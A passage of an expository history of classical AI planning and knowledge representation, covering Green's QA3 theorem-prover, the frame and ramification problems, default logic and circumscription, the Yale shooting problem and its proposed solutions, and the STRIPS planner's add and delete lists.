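Green tried QA3 on questions that other researchers had used to test their own programs. QA3 correctly answered all 23 questions in a chemistry set, including four that the program originally tested on that set had missed.

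The best-known planning problem was McCarthy's monkey and bananas. A monkey has to push a box under some bananas that hang out of reach, climb onto the box, and take them. QA3 found the three actions from eight premises in 1 minute 14 seconds, generating 28 clauses. The task is easier than it sounds because, under these premises, the monkey can move or climb the box from anywhere, so the plan doesn't include walking to it. Green himself called this an "unrealistic axiomatization of this unrealistic problem".

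The Tower of Hanoi was harder. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another using a third peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a disc on a smaller one. Several people wrote premises for the puzzle, but many versions did not lead to a solution. One successful version used a single predicate for the contents of all three pegs. From its 13 premises, QA3 easily found the seven moves needed for three discs. It generated 98 clauses and discarded 73 as redundant, since they corresponded to alternative routes to positions the search had already covered. Of the 25 clauses it kept, 12 were not part of the proof.

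Green reported no solution for four discs, which he said could require a much harder search. The General Problem Solver, an earlier program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, had solved the four-disc version without considering any incorrect states, using measures of progress that George Ernst had chosen to guide it. QA3 had no comparable guidance. It did solve the puzzle of the farmer who has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, and it constructed a small LISP program that sorts two numbers.

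Results for the robot are less clear. In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, Green (1969) announced that QA3 could solve practical problems for a simple robot, but described the work as still in progress. SRI's robot was a cart with a television camera, a range-finder and bumpers. It had no arm, so it could move objects only by pushing them. In one problem it had to push a ramp against a platform and roll up the ramp to reach a box. Green gave premises from which a plan could follow, but no times or clause counts like those for the monkey problem.

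Green offered two ways to describe the ramp. A special premise about climbing ramps would make the proof short. A more general set of premises would define a path as any solid surface that is wide enough, not too steep, and unobstructed up to the robot's height. The robot might then recognise that some other object could serve as a ramp, but he warned that the program might have to derive a significant part of mathematics or physics to solve a simple problem.

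Green did not expect the premises about pushing to be accurate. The robot had no grip on the object and the floor was uneven, so it could not be sure where a push would leave the object. He proposed that the robot push, back away, look, and compare the object's position with the predicted one. If they differed too much, the program would replan from the actual position. The proof provides a prediction for each step, so the robot can detect which step went wrong. Checking each step also allows simpler, less accurate premises, which can shorten the proofs.

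### Where it struggled

Green blamed QA3's slowness mainly on the computer. The SDS 940 gave each user room for only 16,000 words of memory, and LISP had to keep the rest on a magnetic drum. The program took up about 25,000 words, and large problems required 100,000 or more in total. A function call took about 1.5 milliseconds, and even the easy chemistry questions took several seconds each. Green was moving QA3 to a PDP-10, a faster machine with more memory.

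He thought QA3 had problems besides speed. It could not play a real game of chess or checkers or write a long program, and it became "inundated" when it had too many possibly relevant facts. His colleagues at SRI had a milder version of this problem when they gave QA3 300 clauses and used it to suggest drugs for medical cases. The experiment succeeded, but it convinced them that even easy questions required special methods for retrieving facts quickly from a large collection.

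When a search went badly, users could often see how to improve it. They could rewrite the premises, change the search strategy, or have an ordinary LISP program do part of the work. Reprogramming took between a few minutes and several days and required knowledge of LISP. This falls short of McCarthy's aim of improving a program just by telling it facts. Green said that his next system, QA4, should accept more advice about its own performance and require users to know less about how it worked.

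His experience also shows that representation and search are hard to separate in practice. He observed that some representations are better than others only because of the program's search strategy. In one version of the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the user could leave out the condition that a move must produce a legal stack. The program still found only correct solutions, because it worked backwards from a legal final position. But the premises alone were wrong, since they allowed a player to put a large disc on a small one. Anyone who read them without knowing the search strategy would misjudge what the program could do.

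In each new situation, the system had to prove again the facts that an action had left unchanged. A faster computer would not remove this work, and the problem later led SRI researchers to build a different planner, STRIPS.

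## The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the problem of unchanged facts while formalising a telephone call. A caller looks up a friend's number in the telephone book and then dials it. McCarthy and Hayes wanted to prove that this plan gets the two into conversation, and they wrote down seven premises:

1. The caller has the telephone book at the start.
2. The book lists the friend.
3. If someone has the book, and it lists a person, then looking that person up gives them the person's number.
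4. If a person is at home and someone has a telephone, then dialling that person's number gets the two into conversation.
5. The friend is at home at the start.
6. The object named Telephone is a telephone.
7. The caller has Telephone at the start.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises. The caller dials after looking up the number, so premise 4 requires the friend to be at home, and the caller to have the telephone, in the situation after the look-up. Premises 5 and 7 give these facts only for the starting situation, s₀. The premises do not rule out the possibility that the caller loses the telephone while reading the book.

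### Why the effects are not enough

An effect axiom implies nothing about the fluents it does not mention. Premise 3 concerns only what the caller knows after the look-up, so all seven premises are also true in an interpretation where people lose their telephones whenever they open a telephone book. Similarly, the delivery robot's premises did not determine the colour of the wall.

Tying each fact to a situation allows the Advice Taker's traveller to leave his desk. But it also makes "the caller has the telephone in s₀" and "the caller has the telephone after the look-up" separate sentences about separate situations. The second does not follow from the first by logic alone, just as "7 is even" does not follow from "12 is even".

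Premise 6 avoids the difficulty because it mentions no situation, but omitting the situation is safe only for facts that no action can change. In *Research and Applications*, a report on SRI's robot, Raphael (1970) treated "B1 is a box" this way because he did not plan to allow sawing or burning.

Negative facts don't carry over either. In an example from Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Alice is in a room, Bob and Carol are not, and Bob enters. The axiom that anyone who enters is then in the room implies that Bob is there, but not that Alice is still there or that Carol is still outside.

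McCarthy and Hayes repaired their proof by expanding premise 3. In the new version, after the look-up, the caller knows the number and still has whatever he had before, and the friend is still wherever she was. The proof now works, but they called the additions "quite ad hoc". The new premise doesn't cover anyone else's location, so a plan to call a second friend afterwards would need more additions.

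A frame axiom is a premise that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes called the difficulty of having to write so many of these axioms the "frame problem". In a draft, *The Frame Problem Today*, McCarthy (1987) explained that the name came from the co-ordinate frames of geometry and wondered whether "persistence problem" would have been better. Philosophers later used "frame problem" for a wider question about relevance.

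### Counting the frame axioms

With n actions and m fluents, McCarthy and Hayes estimated, a programmer might have to write mn such conditions. The delivery robot has four actions and four fluents, which makes 16 pairs:

| Action | Door open | Parcel in room B | Lamp on | Wall white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | Becomes true | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Close the door | Becomes false | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
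| Carry the parcel to room B | Unchanged | Becomes true | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Switch the lamp on | Unchanged | Unchanged | Becomes true | Unchanged |

Four of the pairs are effects. Each of the other 12 needs a frame axiom, such as this one for carrying and the wall:

∀s (WallWhite(s) → WallWhite(result(carry, s)))

If the wall is white in a situation, it is still white after the robot carries the parcel.

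The robot needs at least 12 of these axioms. The axiom above does not prevent a green wall from turning white, and ruling that out takes a second axiom. Brachman and Levesque (2005) therefore put the number of axioms at about twice the number of actions times the number of fluents. Writing "if and only if" instead of "if … then" covers both cases and keeps the robot's total at 12. Even a fluent that an action can change may need such an axiom. Carrying moves the parcel only if the door is open, so the programmer must also state that the parcel stays where it is when the robot tries to carry it through a closed door.

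Even short plans depend on these axioms. Suppose the goal is to have the parcel in room B and the lamp on, and the robot opens the door, switches the lamp on and carries the parcel. To prove that this works, the program needs the frame axioms that switching the lamp on leaves the door open and that carrying the parcel leaves the lamp on. Without the axiom about the door, it can't prove that the parcel arrives, because the premises allow switching the lamp on to close the door. If the robot leaves the lamp until last, the program needs only one frame axiom, that switching the lamp on does not move the parcel. Green's example of pushing an object from b to c to d needed none, because each push produced what the next one required.

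If the robot has 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, and each action changes five fluents, then 500 of the 100,000 action-fluent pairs are effects and the other 99,500 each need a frame axiom. That is 199 frame axioms for every effect. Each new action that changes five fluents adds another 995.

Quantifiers reduce the work somewhat. In *The Frame Problem in the 1980s*, a set of notes, McCarthy (1980) used a single axiom to state that moving any block leaves the colour of every block unchanged. The number of axioms therefore depends on how many kinds of action and property there are, not on how many blocks. McCarthy still thought it "unreasonable and even infeasible" to write down the 1987 draft's mn axioms for a general database of common sense. He added that they must be unnecessary, because people are not conscious of large numbers of frame facts and don't mention them when they describe actions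 to each other. This argument is less secure, since people may rely on facts without being conscious of them. McCarthy and Hayes had themselves warned against trusting introspection in 1969, since "we may only think we use facts".

Frame axioms can also be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example that moving an object does not change its colour, which is false when someone moves the object into a pot of paint. The programmer then has to rewrite the axiom, as with the robot's broken wheel. Most of the other 99,500 axioms probably have exceptions that nobody has thought of yet.

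### Carrying each fact forward

Even if someone writes all the frame axioms, the program still has to apply them. In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) distinguishes the representational problem of specifying what actions leave unchanged from the inferential problem of computing it. In his example, a nephew murders his aunt by pouring poisoned milk into her tea, which she then drinks. Under one effect axiom, mixing poisoned milk into tea makes the tea poisonous. Under another, a living person who drinks something poisonous dies. To apply the second axiom, the program must first prove that the aunt is still alive after the nephew pours the milk, because the premises state only that she was alive before he poured it.

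The proof here needs only one frame axiom, that people stay alive when substances are mixed. If the nephew had first laid the table, lit the fire and fetched the cups, the proof would need three more inferences to show that the aunt is still alive and three to show that the milk is still poisoned. Writing the frame axioms more compactly would not remove these steps.

Raphael described the same problem for the robot. After the robot moves, the program cannot deduce where a box is until it applies an axiom that everything except the robot stays where it was. He complained of the effort of "dragging along" the unaffected facts. In a companion note, *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, Raphael (1970) wrote that the program must re-establish all unchanged and irrelevant properties after every step. A finished proof needs only the facts it uses, so for such a proof this claim is too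 strong. But a program still searching for a plan cannot determine which facts those will be, and it may examine many situations that never become part of the plan.

Green had blamed QA3's slowness mainly on the computer, but Raphael thought the frame problem was the major reason that QA3 was extremely inefficient at all but the most trivial planning. He estimated that if 1,000 facts describe a situation, six actions are plausible at each point, and a task takes four actions, the program may have to consider about 1,000 situations. Storing every fact about each situation takes a million entries. If each action changes three facts, storing only the changes takes about 3,000 entries, but the program then has to determine which of the original facts still hold after several actions. A modern computer can easily hold a million facts, but each additional action in the plan multiplies the number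 of situations by about six.

Raphael therefore saw the frame problem as a search for a practical method. He compared it to the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, for which straightforward methods exist but are usually useless. McCarthy and Hayes had treated the frame problem as a question of representation, and a solution to one of these problems may not solve the other.

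Richard Waldinger, in Raphael's group, suggested storing all the facts about a situation as a single collection, which would have dealt with both problems. The axiom for going somewhere would replace the robot's old location with the new one, and a variable would stand for everything else in the collection, so one inference would carry all the other facts forward. Raphael doubted that this was practical, partly because the facts would become data inside a predicate, which restricts what the program can deduce from them. In the planner STRIPS, a procedure separate from the theorem prover added and deleted the facts listed for each action and kept the rest.

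The AI researcher Drew McDermott claimed that handling the frame problem in logic necessarily takes a lot of computation. In his 1987 draft, McCarthy reminded himself to answer this, and noted that solving the Tower of Hanoi doesn't change the colours of the discs. Presumably he meant that a program could prove once that no move changes a disc's colour and apply this to the whole solution, without repeating the inference for every move, but the draft contains no such proof.

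### What moves with the parcel

Suppose the robot's parcel contains a letter. An axiom stating that the letter stays in room A when the robot carries the parcel out would be false, although it looks as harmless as the one about the wall. The programmer could list the letter's new location as another effect of carrying, but would then have to do the same for everything else that might be in the parcel. The ramification problem is how to represent the indirect effects of an action without listing them all.

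A general premise that whatever is in the parcel is in the same room as the parcel seems better. Together with a frame axiom that the letter stays in the parcel, it implies that the letter is in room B. But if the program also has the false frame axiom that the letter stays in room A, and a premise that nothing is in two rooms at once, its premises contradict each other. Removing either frame axiom resolves the contradiction, and the general premise does not determine which one to remove. If the programmer removes the axiom that the letter stays in the parcel, the program concludes that the letter has fallen out.

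Raphael encountered this problem when one box, B2, was on top of another, B1. If the program specifies only that pushing B1 changes B1's location, it will keep any earlier derived fact that B2 is in the old place, even though B2 has moved too. The designers of STRIPS planned to divide predicates into primitive and derived ones. The program would store each derived fact with the primitive facts it depended on, and would stop using the derived fact once any of those primitive facts was removed.

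McCarthy's 1980 notes describe a similar division for blocks, where "on" is primary and "above" is secondary, because which blocks are above others depends on which are on others. He doubted that common sense knowledge in general divides so neatly. He pointed out that if Pat went from Palo Alto to Boston, whether his wife, car or clothes went with him depends on whether he moved there or just took a trip. An axiom about the effects of "going" cannot give the right answer in both cases.

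### The first remedies

McCarthy and Hayes sketched three ways to avoid writing all the frame axioms. One gave the problem its name. The programmer declares that certain fluents belong to a frame, and describes each action by the fluents it changes. The program presumes that all the others stay the same. They compared this to an assignment in a programming language, which gives one variable a new value and leaves the rest alone. Going from x to y becomes

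location(p) := tryfor(y, x)

where tryfor(y, x) is y if person p can get to y, and x if something bars the way. No separate axiom is necessary for the colour of the walls or the location of the telephone, because assignments never change other variables.

For the robot with 100 actions, this replaces 99,500 frame axioms with 100 descriptions, one for each action, of what changes. However, McCarthy and Hayes noticed that components of a situation can be independent in some circumstances and dependent in others. For example, the letter's location is independent of the parcel's until somebody puts the letter in the parcel. They suggested that the block structure of the programming language ALGOL might help, but did not explore it. McCarthy later called it a "rather naive" solution to assume that an action changes only what its description mentions. In 1987 he still found frames too rigid for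 a common-sense database that people would keep extending.

Another idea drew on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's theory of counterfactuals. The program would first assume that every fluent keeps its value, so after the robot opens the door, the door would be both closed, as before, and open, as an effect of the action. The program would then use Rescher's theory to restore consistency, and whatever it removed would be what the action had changed. This could also deal with indirect effects if the program removed the letter's old location and kept the statement that the letter is in the parcel. McCarthy and Hayes had not investigated the details.

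The last proposal was to add the operators "normally", "consistent" and "probably" to the logic. If a sentence is normally true and is consistent with everything the program has already accepted, the program may conclude that it is probably true. McCarthy and Hayes introduced the operators mainly to deal with things that can go wrong with a telephone call, and suggested that they might also handle many of the problems that had led them to frames. For example, someone who has a telephone normally still has it after looking up a number, so the program could conclude that the caller probably still has the telephone, unless a premise implied otherwise.

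This would make exceptions easier to handle, but would not by itself reduce the number of axioms. A programmer who wrote a separate "normally" sentence for every pair of action and fluent would still need 99,500 sentences. A single sentence saying that fluents normally persist could replace them all, but only if the language treats fluents as objects, so that a quantifier can range over them.

The same operators seemed to suit both problems, so McCarthy suspected that the frame problem was part of the qualification problem. In his 1980 notes, he compared the frame problem to the left ear of an elephant and wrote that Hayes considered it a separate and easier problem.

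The rule for "consistent" was also hard to use. McCarthy and Hayes acknowledged that no program can always determine whether a sentence is consistent with the others, and proposed settling for whatever a particular proof procedure could show. They expected a program to sometimes conclude that something was both probably true and probably false, and thought this should start a search for a contradiction. They warned that the ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless". The rule also breaks monotonicity, because the program would have to withdraw its conclusion about the telephone if someone told it that the caller had dropped the telephone down a well.

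## Default reasoning and the Yale shooting problem

By 1980, the operators that McCarthy and Hayes had sketched had several precisely defined successors. That year, Raymond Reiter published default logic, McDermott and Jon Doyle published a nonmonotonic logic, and McCarthy published circumscription. Each seemed able to replace the frame axioms with a single rule that a fact stays true unless something ends it. Peter Mott writes in *Default non-monotonic logic* that Bertrand Russell once called this principle "cosmic laziness".

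The rule needs a nonmonotonic logic, because a program that has concluded that a door is still closed must withdraw this when it learns that somebody opened the door. (There are monotonic ways to avoid frame axioms, but they require a premise that the known causes of change are the only ones.)

### Default rules and extensions

Reiter's logic adds default rules to ordinary first-order premises. A default rule has the form

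α : β / γ

and means that if the program has accepted α, and β is consistent with everything it has accepted, then it may accept γ too. In the simplest rules β and γ are the same sentence, as in

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

If x is a bird, and nothing the program has accepted implies that x does not fly, the program concludes that x flies.

What is consistent depends on what the program has already concluded from other defaults. It therefore starts from its premises and applies one default at a time. When no default can add anything more, the accepted sentences and their logical consequences form an extension. (Reiter's full definition also covers rules in which β and γ differ.)

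There can be several extensions. Suppose that Quakers are normally pacifists, that Republicans normally are not, and that Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican:

- quaker(x) : pacifist(x) / pacifist(x)
- republican(x) : ¬pacifist(x) / ¬pacifist(x)

If the program applies the rule for Quakers first, it concludes that Nixon is a pacifist, which blocks the rule for Republicans. Applying the rule for Republicans first leads to the opposite conclusion and blocks the rule for Quakers.

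Reiter thought a program should select one extension and reason within it until new information forces a change. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), Hanks and McDermott objected that no procedure can isolate a single extension. They counted a sentence as a conclusion only if it is in every extension. By that standard, the program concludes nothing about whether Nixon is a pacifist. This seems right, because the premises give no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

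### Circumscription and minimal models

Circumscription leaves first-order logic as it is and adds to the premises. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, first meant it for missing preconditions, so that a program could assume that nothing is wrong with a boat unless its premises imply otherwise. The method assumes that a predicate P is true only of the things it has to be true of. Let K(P) be the premises, and let K(Φ) be the same premises with Φ in place of P. To circumscribe P, the program adds

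K(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

where Φ can be any property that the language can express. If Φ would also satisfy the premises, and everything with property Φ has property P, then nothing else has property P.

In one of McCarthy's examples, the premises are that a, b and c are blocks. Let Φ(x) mean that x is a, b or c. The premises remain true if Φ replaces "is a block", and everything with property Φ is a block, so the program concludes that a, b and c are the only blocks. If someone adds that d is a block, Φ doesn't satisfy the new premises and the program can no longer conclude this.

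Circumscription can also be described in terms of models, which are interpretations that make all the premises true. A model is minimal in P if no other model with the same domain makes P true of only a proper subset of the same things. McCarthy proved that whatever the program derives by circumscribing P is true in every model that is minimal in P. For example, if the only premise is that a or b is a block, then a is the only block in some minimal models and b is the only block in others. If a and b are different things, the program can conclude that there is exactly one block, but not which one it is.

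Nixon's case works the same way. The premises are now that a Quaker is a pacifist unless he is an abnormal Quaker, and that a Republican is not a pacifist unless he is an abnormal Republican. Nixon is both, so he has to be abnormal in one of these respects. He is an abnormal Quaker in some minimal models and an abnormal Republican in others, so whether he is a pacifist remains undecided, as in default logic.

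### A single premise for persistence

To apply circumscription to the frame problem, McCarthy treated facts as objects. He could then write one premise about all of them, where holds(f, s) means that fact f is true in situation s:

∀f ∀a ∀s (holds(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s)))

AB(f, a, s) means that fact f is abnormal with respect to action a in situation s, because doing a in s stops f from staying true. If f is true and not abnormal in this way, it is still true after the action. The programmer adds a premise for each known exception, for example that being awake is abnormal with respect to going to sleep.

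The persistence premise is of little use by itself. If John wakes up and eats breakfast, the program can conclude that he is still awake only if it can prove that eating breakfast is not one of the exceptions. McCarthy therefore proposed circumscribing AB, so that the program would assume an exception only where its premises require one.

### Load, wait, shoot

Steve Hanks and McDermott, who were at Yale, checked whether this actually works. They used a story in which a man is alive, and someone loads a gun, waits for a while and shoots him. There are four premises:

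1. holds(alive, s₀). The man is alive at the start.
2. ∀s holds(loaded, result(load, s)). After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. ∀s (holds(loaded, s) → AB(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, result(shoot, s))). If the gun is loaded, shooting is abnormal with respect to the man's being alive, and he is dead afterwards.
4. The persistence premise above.

The man can't be both alive and dead. Let s₁ be the situation after loading, s₂ the situation after waiting and s₃ the situation after shooting. Waiting has no stated effects, so people expect the gun to stay loaded and the man to die.

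Working forwards from s₀ produces one minimal model, which is the intended one. Nothing requires loading to be abnormal with respect to his being alive, so he is alive in s₁, and the gun is loaded there by premise 2. Nothing requires waiting to be abnormal either, so in s₂ he is still alive and the gun is still loaded. Premise 3 then makes the shot abnormal, and he is dead in s₃.

We can also work backwards from s₃, assuming that the shot is not abnormal with respect to the man's being alive. By premise 3, the gun cannot have been loaded in s₂. But it was loaded in s₁, so by premise 4 waiting must have been abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded. On this assumption, the man is alive throughout.

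| Situation | Intended model | Unloading model |
|---|---|---|
| s₀, at the start | Alive | Alive |
| s₁, after loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| s₂, after waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| s₃, after shooting | Dead, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| Only abnormality | AB(alive, shoot, s₂) | AB(loaded, wait, s₁) |

(The gun is still loaded at the end of the intended model because no premise says that firing empties it.)

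Each of the two models has exactly one abnormality among the three events. Every model must have at least one, because if waiting is normal, the gun stays loaded, and premise 3 makes the shot abnormal. Neither model's set of abnormalities is a subset of the other's, so both are minimal. A model in which the man dies during the wait is not minimal, because if the gun stays loaded, premise 3 still makes the shot abnormal, which gives two abnormalities when one is enough.

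Circumscription therefore yields only what is true in both models. The program can conclude that the man is alive in s₂, but about s₃ it can conclude only that he is alive or dead. A longer search would not settle which, because the uncertainty comes from how circumscription compares models.

Counting abnormalities would not help either, since each model has one. *Causality, Modality and Explanation* (2008) adds that the amount of change in a story depends on which primitive terms the language contains. Suppose we add a fluent for whether the man's wife has a living husband. His death then makes two fluents false, while the gun becoming unloaded still makes only one false, so a program that minimized the number of changes would choose the story in which he survives.

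### How far the failure extends

This test became known as the Yale shooting problem. Hanks and McDermott argued that the choice of logic makes no difference. In default logic, they replaced the circumscription of AB with a default rule that nothing is abnormal if this is consistent, and got two extensions that match the two models. They reported the same failure in the nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had developed with Doyle. The failure also appeared when they replaced the situation calculus with a simplified version of McDermott's logic of time, so the situation calculus was not the cause.

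They found the conflict surprising because there is only one default rule. In the Nixon example, two rules support opposite conclusions, but here a single rule conflicts with itself, because assuming that one thing is normal forces something else to be abnormal. The program is right to leave the question open in Nixon's case, but most people have a definite answer here, and the logic provides no way to distinguish the two kinds of case.

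Hanks and McDermott concluded that the three logics are inherently unable to represent this kind of reasoning. They also complained more broadly that a researcher first works out which models he wants and then looks for a circumscription axiom that selects them, so the real theory is the principle he used to choose the models. In a passage that Mott quotes from the journal version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), they added that people had used circumscription only to check conclusions they already had in mind.

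McCarthy had already replied to an earlier report by the pair in January 1986, in his file *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986). He wrote that they had raised important problems for artificial intelligence, but that he was "surprised at the generality of your pessimistic conclusions" given how little evidence they had. He suggested that all three formalisms might handle the story with different axioms, such as ones that treat causes as objects. To show that logic could not do this reasoning, they would have to find a general property that the reasoning requires and that logical systems lack. Researchers had done this once before, when they discovered that common sense requires nonmonotonic reasoning.

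He also defended how circumscription handles the Nixon example, writing that it doesn't need a unique minimal model because it should "answer those questions it can and pass on those it can't." If Republicans are normally conservative, and Quakers normally affirm rather than swear oaths, the program still concludes that Nixon is conservative and affirms. He admitted that this did not answer the main problem.

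Hanks and McDermott had shown that one natural set of axioms fails in several logics, and McCarthy was right that this evidence doesn't rule out other axioms. Their complaint about method is harder to dismiss, because everyone who repaired the axioms knew in advance that the man was supposed to die.

### Preferring later changes

Of the two constructions, only the forward one gives the right answer. Yoav Shoham turned this into the principle of preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This favours the intended model, whose abnormality happens at the shot, over the unloading model, whose abnormality happens earlier, during the wait. Shoham built a new logic around this principle and showed that, for a restricted class of theories, exactly one model is preferred. Lifschitz reached a similar result with pointwise circumscription, which minimises a predicate at one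 point at a time and lets the programmer give earlier points priority.

In *The Logic of Persistence*, Henry Kautz found a third way to prefer later changes. Hanks had written a program that works from past to future, calculating how long each fact persists, and it correctly concludes that the man dies. Kautz gave a circumscription formula that expresses the same preference without a procedure. He proved that it solves the shooting problem but also described a case where it fails.

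Suppose Kautz parks his car at time 1 and learns at time 1000 that it is gone. Because his formula puts changes as late as possible, it implies that the car disappeared at the last possible moment, though a thief could have taken it five minutes after he parked. Ordinary circumscription allows the car to have disappeared at any of 999 moments, since each requires only a single change. It therefore implies only that the car disappeared at one of them, which is the sensible answer. Putting changes late thus corrects the prediction about the gun but gives an unjustified explanation of the missing car.

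Andrew Baker's variation, the Stanford Murder Mystery, is another problem about the past. A man is alive at first, someone waits and then shoots, and the man is dead. We aren't told whether the gun was loaded at the start. The obvious explanation is that it was, but preferring late changes does not yield this conclusion under the premises above. Whether or not the gun was loaded, the only abnormality is the man's death at the shot, though his death has no explanation if the gun was unloaded. The abnormality occurs at the same time in both cases, so neither is preferable.

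The principle can also be wrong about the future. Hanks and McDermott noted that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, one could reasonably assume the gun was no longer loaded. Kautz thought the order of time often works because it follows the order of physical causes. The loaded gun can cause the man's death, but his survival cannot unload the gun. Kautz wrote that handling persistence properly required "a richer theory of causation".

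### Reasoning in one direction

A program has to reason backwards to build the unloading model, from the man's survival to an unloaded gun. A formalism that treats its premises as one-way rules does not allow this inference. Mott wrote the murder story in Prolog, and the program concluded that the man died. He could not explain why Prolog, which also seems to minimise predicates, produced the intended model.

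A likely explanation is that Prolog takes a fact to persist when it can't find a rule by which something ended it. It has no rule by which waiting unloads a gun, so the gun stays loaded, and the man dies by the rule for shooting with a loaded gun. Prolog never assumes that he survives and then revises the past to fit. *Disjunctive Logic Programs with Inheritance* gives a later version in answer set programming, another form of logic programming. Its persistence rules are also defaults, but the program has only one answer set (the counterpart of an extension), in which the man dies.

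The murder mystery, however, requires reasoning backward from the death to a loaded gun, and rules that lead only from earlier facts to later ones do not allow that inference. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) classes the murder mystery and the stolen car problem as explanation problems, and the Yale shooting problem as a projection problem.

### Changing what the comparison holds fixed

The way models are compared can be changed. In the shooting problem, circumscription lets the facts in each situation vary while it minimizes abnormalities. This allows the unloading model, in which the gun is unloaded in s₂ and shooting is therefore not abnormal.

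*Temporal Projection and Explanation* (Baker and Ginsberg, 1989) offered a repair that changes this comparison. In Baker's version, the comparison holds fixed which facts are true in each situation and lets the result function vary. An extra premise guarantees that a situation exists for every possible combination of facts, even if it is never reached. Every model therefore contains a situation in which the man is alive and the gun is loaded, and shooting in that situation is abnormal. Unloading the gun during the wait no longer avoids this abnormality and only adds another. The comparison therefore favours a result function under which waiting in s₁ leads to a situation where the gun is still loaded.

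This also solves the murder mystery if the starting situation is allowed to vary too. Shooting a living man with a loaded gun is already abnormal in every model. If the gun had been unloaded, his death would require another abnormality, so the program infers that the gun was loaded.

The method is reliable for predicting the future when each action has only one possible outcome. In other cases it can go wrong (*Two counterexamples related to Baker's approach to the frame problem*, *Artificial Intelligence*, 1996). The extra premise also has to match the facts exactly. If it leaves out a possible combination, the unwanted model can return. If it includes an impossible one, such as a letter that is inside a parcel but in a different room, it contradicts the other premises.

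### Stating causes

Lifschitz followed the route that McCarthy had suggested and wrote axioms about causes. His predicate causes(a, f, v) means that action a, when it succeeds, gives fluent f the value v. The axioms for the story are:

- causes(load, loaded, true)
- causes(shoot, loaded, false)
- causes(shoot, alive, false)
- precond(loaded, shoot), which means that shooting succeeds only if the gun is loaded

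Two general axioms complete the theory. A successful action gives each fluent the value that the action causes, and a fluent that the action does not affect keeps its value. The program circumscribes "causes" and "precond" instead of AB.

The repair works because these predicates do not mention situations. For the gun to become unloaded during the wait, waiting would have to cause guns to be unloaded, which adds a fourth causal fact to the three above. In the original version, that extra change avoided the abnormality of the shot, but here it avoids nothing because "shooting causes death" is a premise whether or not the gun is loaded. The unloading model is therefore no longer minimal, and ordinary circumscription yields the man's death. Hanks and McDermott's claim that the published versions of circumscription could not express the right preference thus holds for their axioms but not in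 general. Lifschitz's axioms also solve the murder mystery, since the man's death would need another cause if the gun had been unloaded.

John Pollock's reasoning program OSCAR gives causes priority in a different way. One rule lets it assume that a fact persists, another lets it infer effects from causes, and a third cancels the assumption of persistence where the two conflict. OSCAR assumes that the gun stays loaded because no known cause would unload it. It then infers that the shot kills the man, which overrides the assumption that he stays alive. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* calls this the first implemented, fully general solution to the frame problem, but solving the shooting problem alone is weak evidence that it is fully general.

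Norman McCain and Hudson Turner went further in 1997 and required every fact to have a cause. *Representing First-Order Causal Theories by Logic Programs* (2011) describes their causal rules, which have the form F ⇐ G. Such a rule means that if G is true, there is a cause for F to be true. A history counts as a model only if the rules explain everything in it. Persistence is also a causal rule. If a fluent has the same value before and after an event, its earlier value is a cause of its later one. The starting facts and the actions need no further explanation.

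A history in which waiting unloads the gun breaks this requirement. The gun is loaded in s₁ and waiting has no effects, so nothing causes the gun to be unloaded in s₂. *Example*, a tutorial page from the University of Texas, shows the story run on CCalc, a program that uses causal rules of this kind. The user asks whether the man can be alive after someone loads the gun, waits and shoots, and CCalc determines that this is inconsistent with the premises.

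The stolen car problem is harder for these causal theories. Suppose that the only action in the story is waiting. Under Lifschitz's axioms, the car can be missing only if waiting causes cars to disappear. Waiting would then have this effect every time, so the axioms imply that the car vanished during the first wait. Under McCain and Turner's rules, nothing explains the disappearance, and adding the fact that the car is gone leaves the premises with no model. Their rules give the sensible answer, that a thief took the car at some unknown time, only if the programmer has thought to include theft as something that can happen at any moment.

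## Solutions to the frame problem and their conditions

STRIPS, a planner built at SRI fifteen years before Hanks and McDermott published the Yale shooting problem, avoids that problem. For each action in a plan, it deletes the facts the action ends, adds the facts the action brings about, and keeps everything else, without reasoning about whether each fact persists. Waiting deletes no facts, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills the man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDermott named this the "sleeping dog" strategy because the program leaves unaffected facts alone.

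### Adding and deleting facts

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, represented each situation by a set of first-order sentences, which they called a world model. Every action has a precondition and two lists. For pushing object k from m to n, these are:

- Precondition: the robot is at m, and k is at m.
- Delete list: the robot is at m; k is at m.
- Add list: the robot is at n; k is at n.

STRIPS uses an improved version of QA3 to prove that an action's precondition or the goal holds in a world model, but it does not use proof to get from one world model to the next. In a 1970 note, which Raphael included in his report, Fikes and Nilsson explained that they had taken the transition between world models "out of the formal deductive system entirely". They thought Green's method was inefficient partly because it combined the search for a plan with the search for proofs about each situation.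 They considered the need to prove repeatedly that things had not changed an even more serious drawback.

To choose actions, STRIPS looks at where a proof gets stuck, an idea it adapts from the General Problem Solver. Suppose the robot is at a, boxes 1, 2 and 3 are at b, c and d, and the goal is to have all three boxes in one place. The proof of the goal fails, but it could continue if box 2 were at b. Pushing box 2 there would help, so the precondition of that push becomes a new goal, and STRIPS sends the robot to box 2 first. The finished plan has four steps:

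| Step | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Go from a to c | Robot at a | Robot at c |
| Push box 2 from c to b | Robot at c, box 2 at c | Robot at b, box 2 at b |
| Go from b to d | Robot at b | Robot at d |
| Push box 3 from d to b | Robot at d, box 3 at d | Robot at b, box 3 at b |

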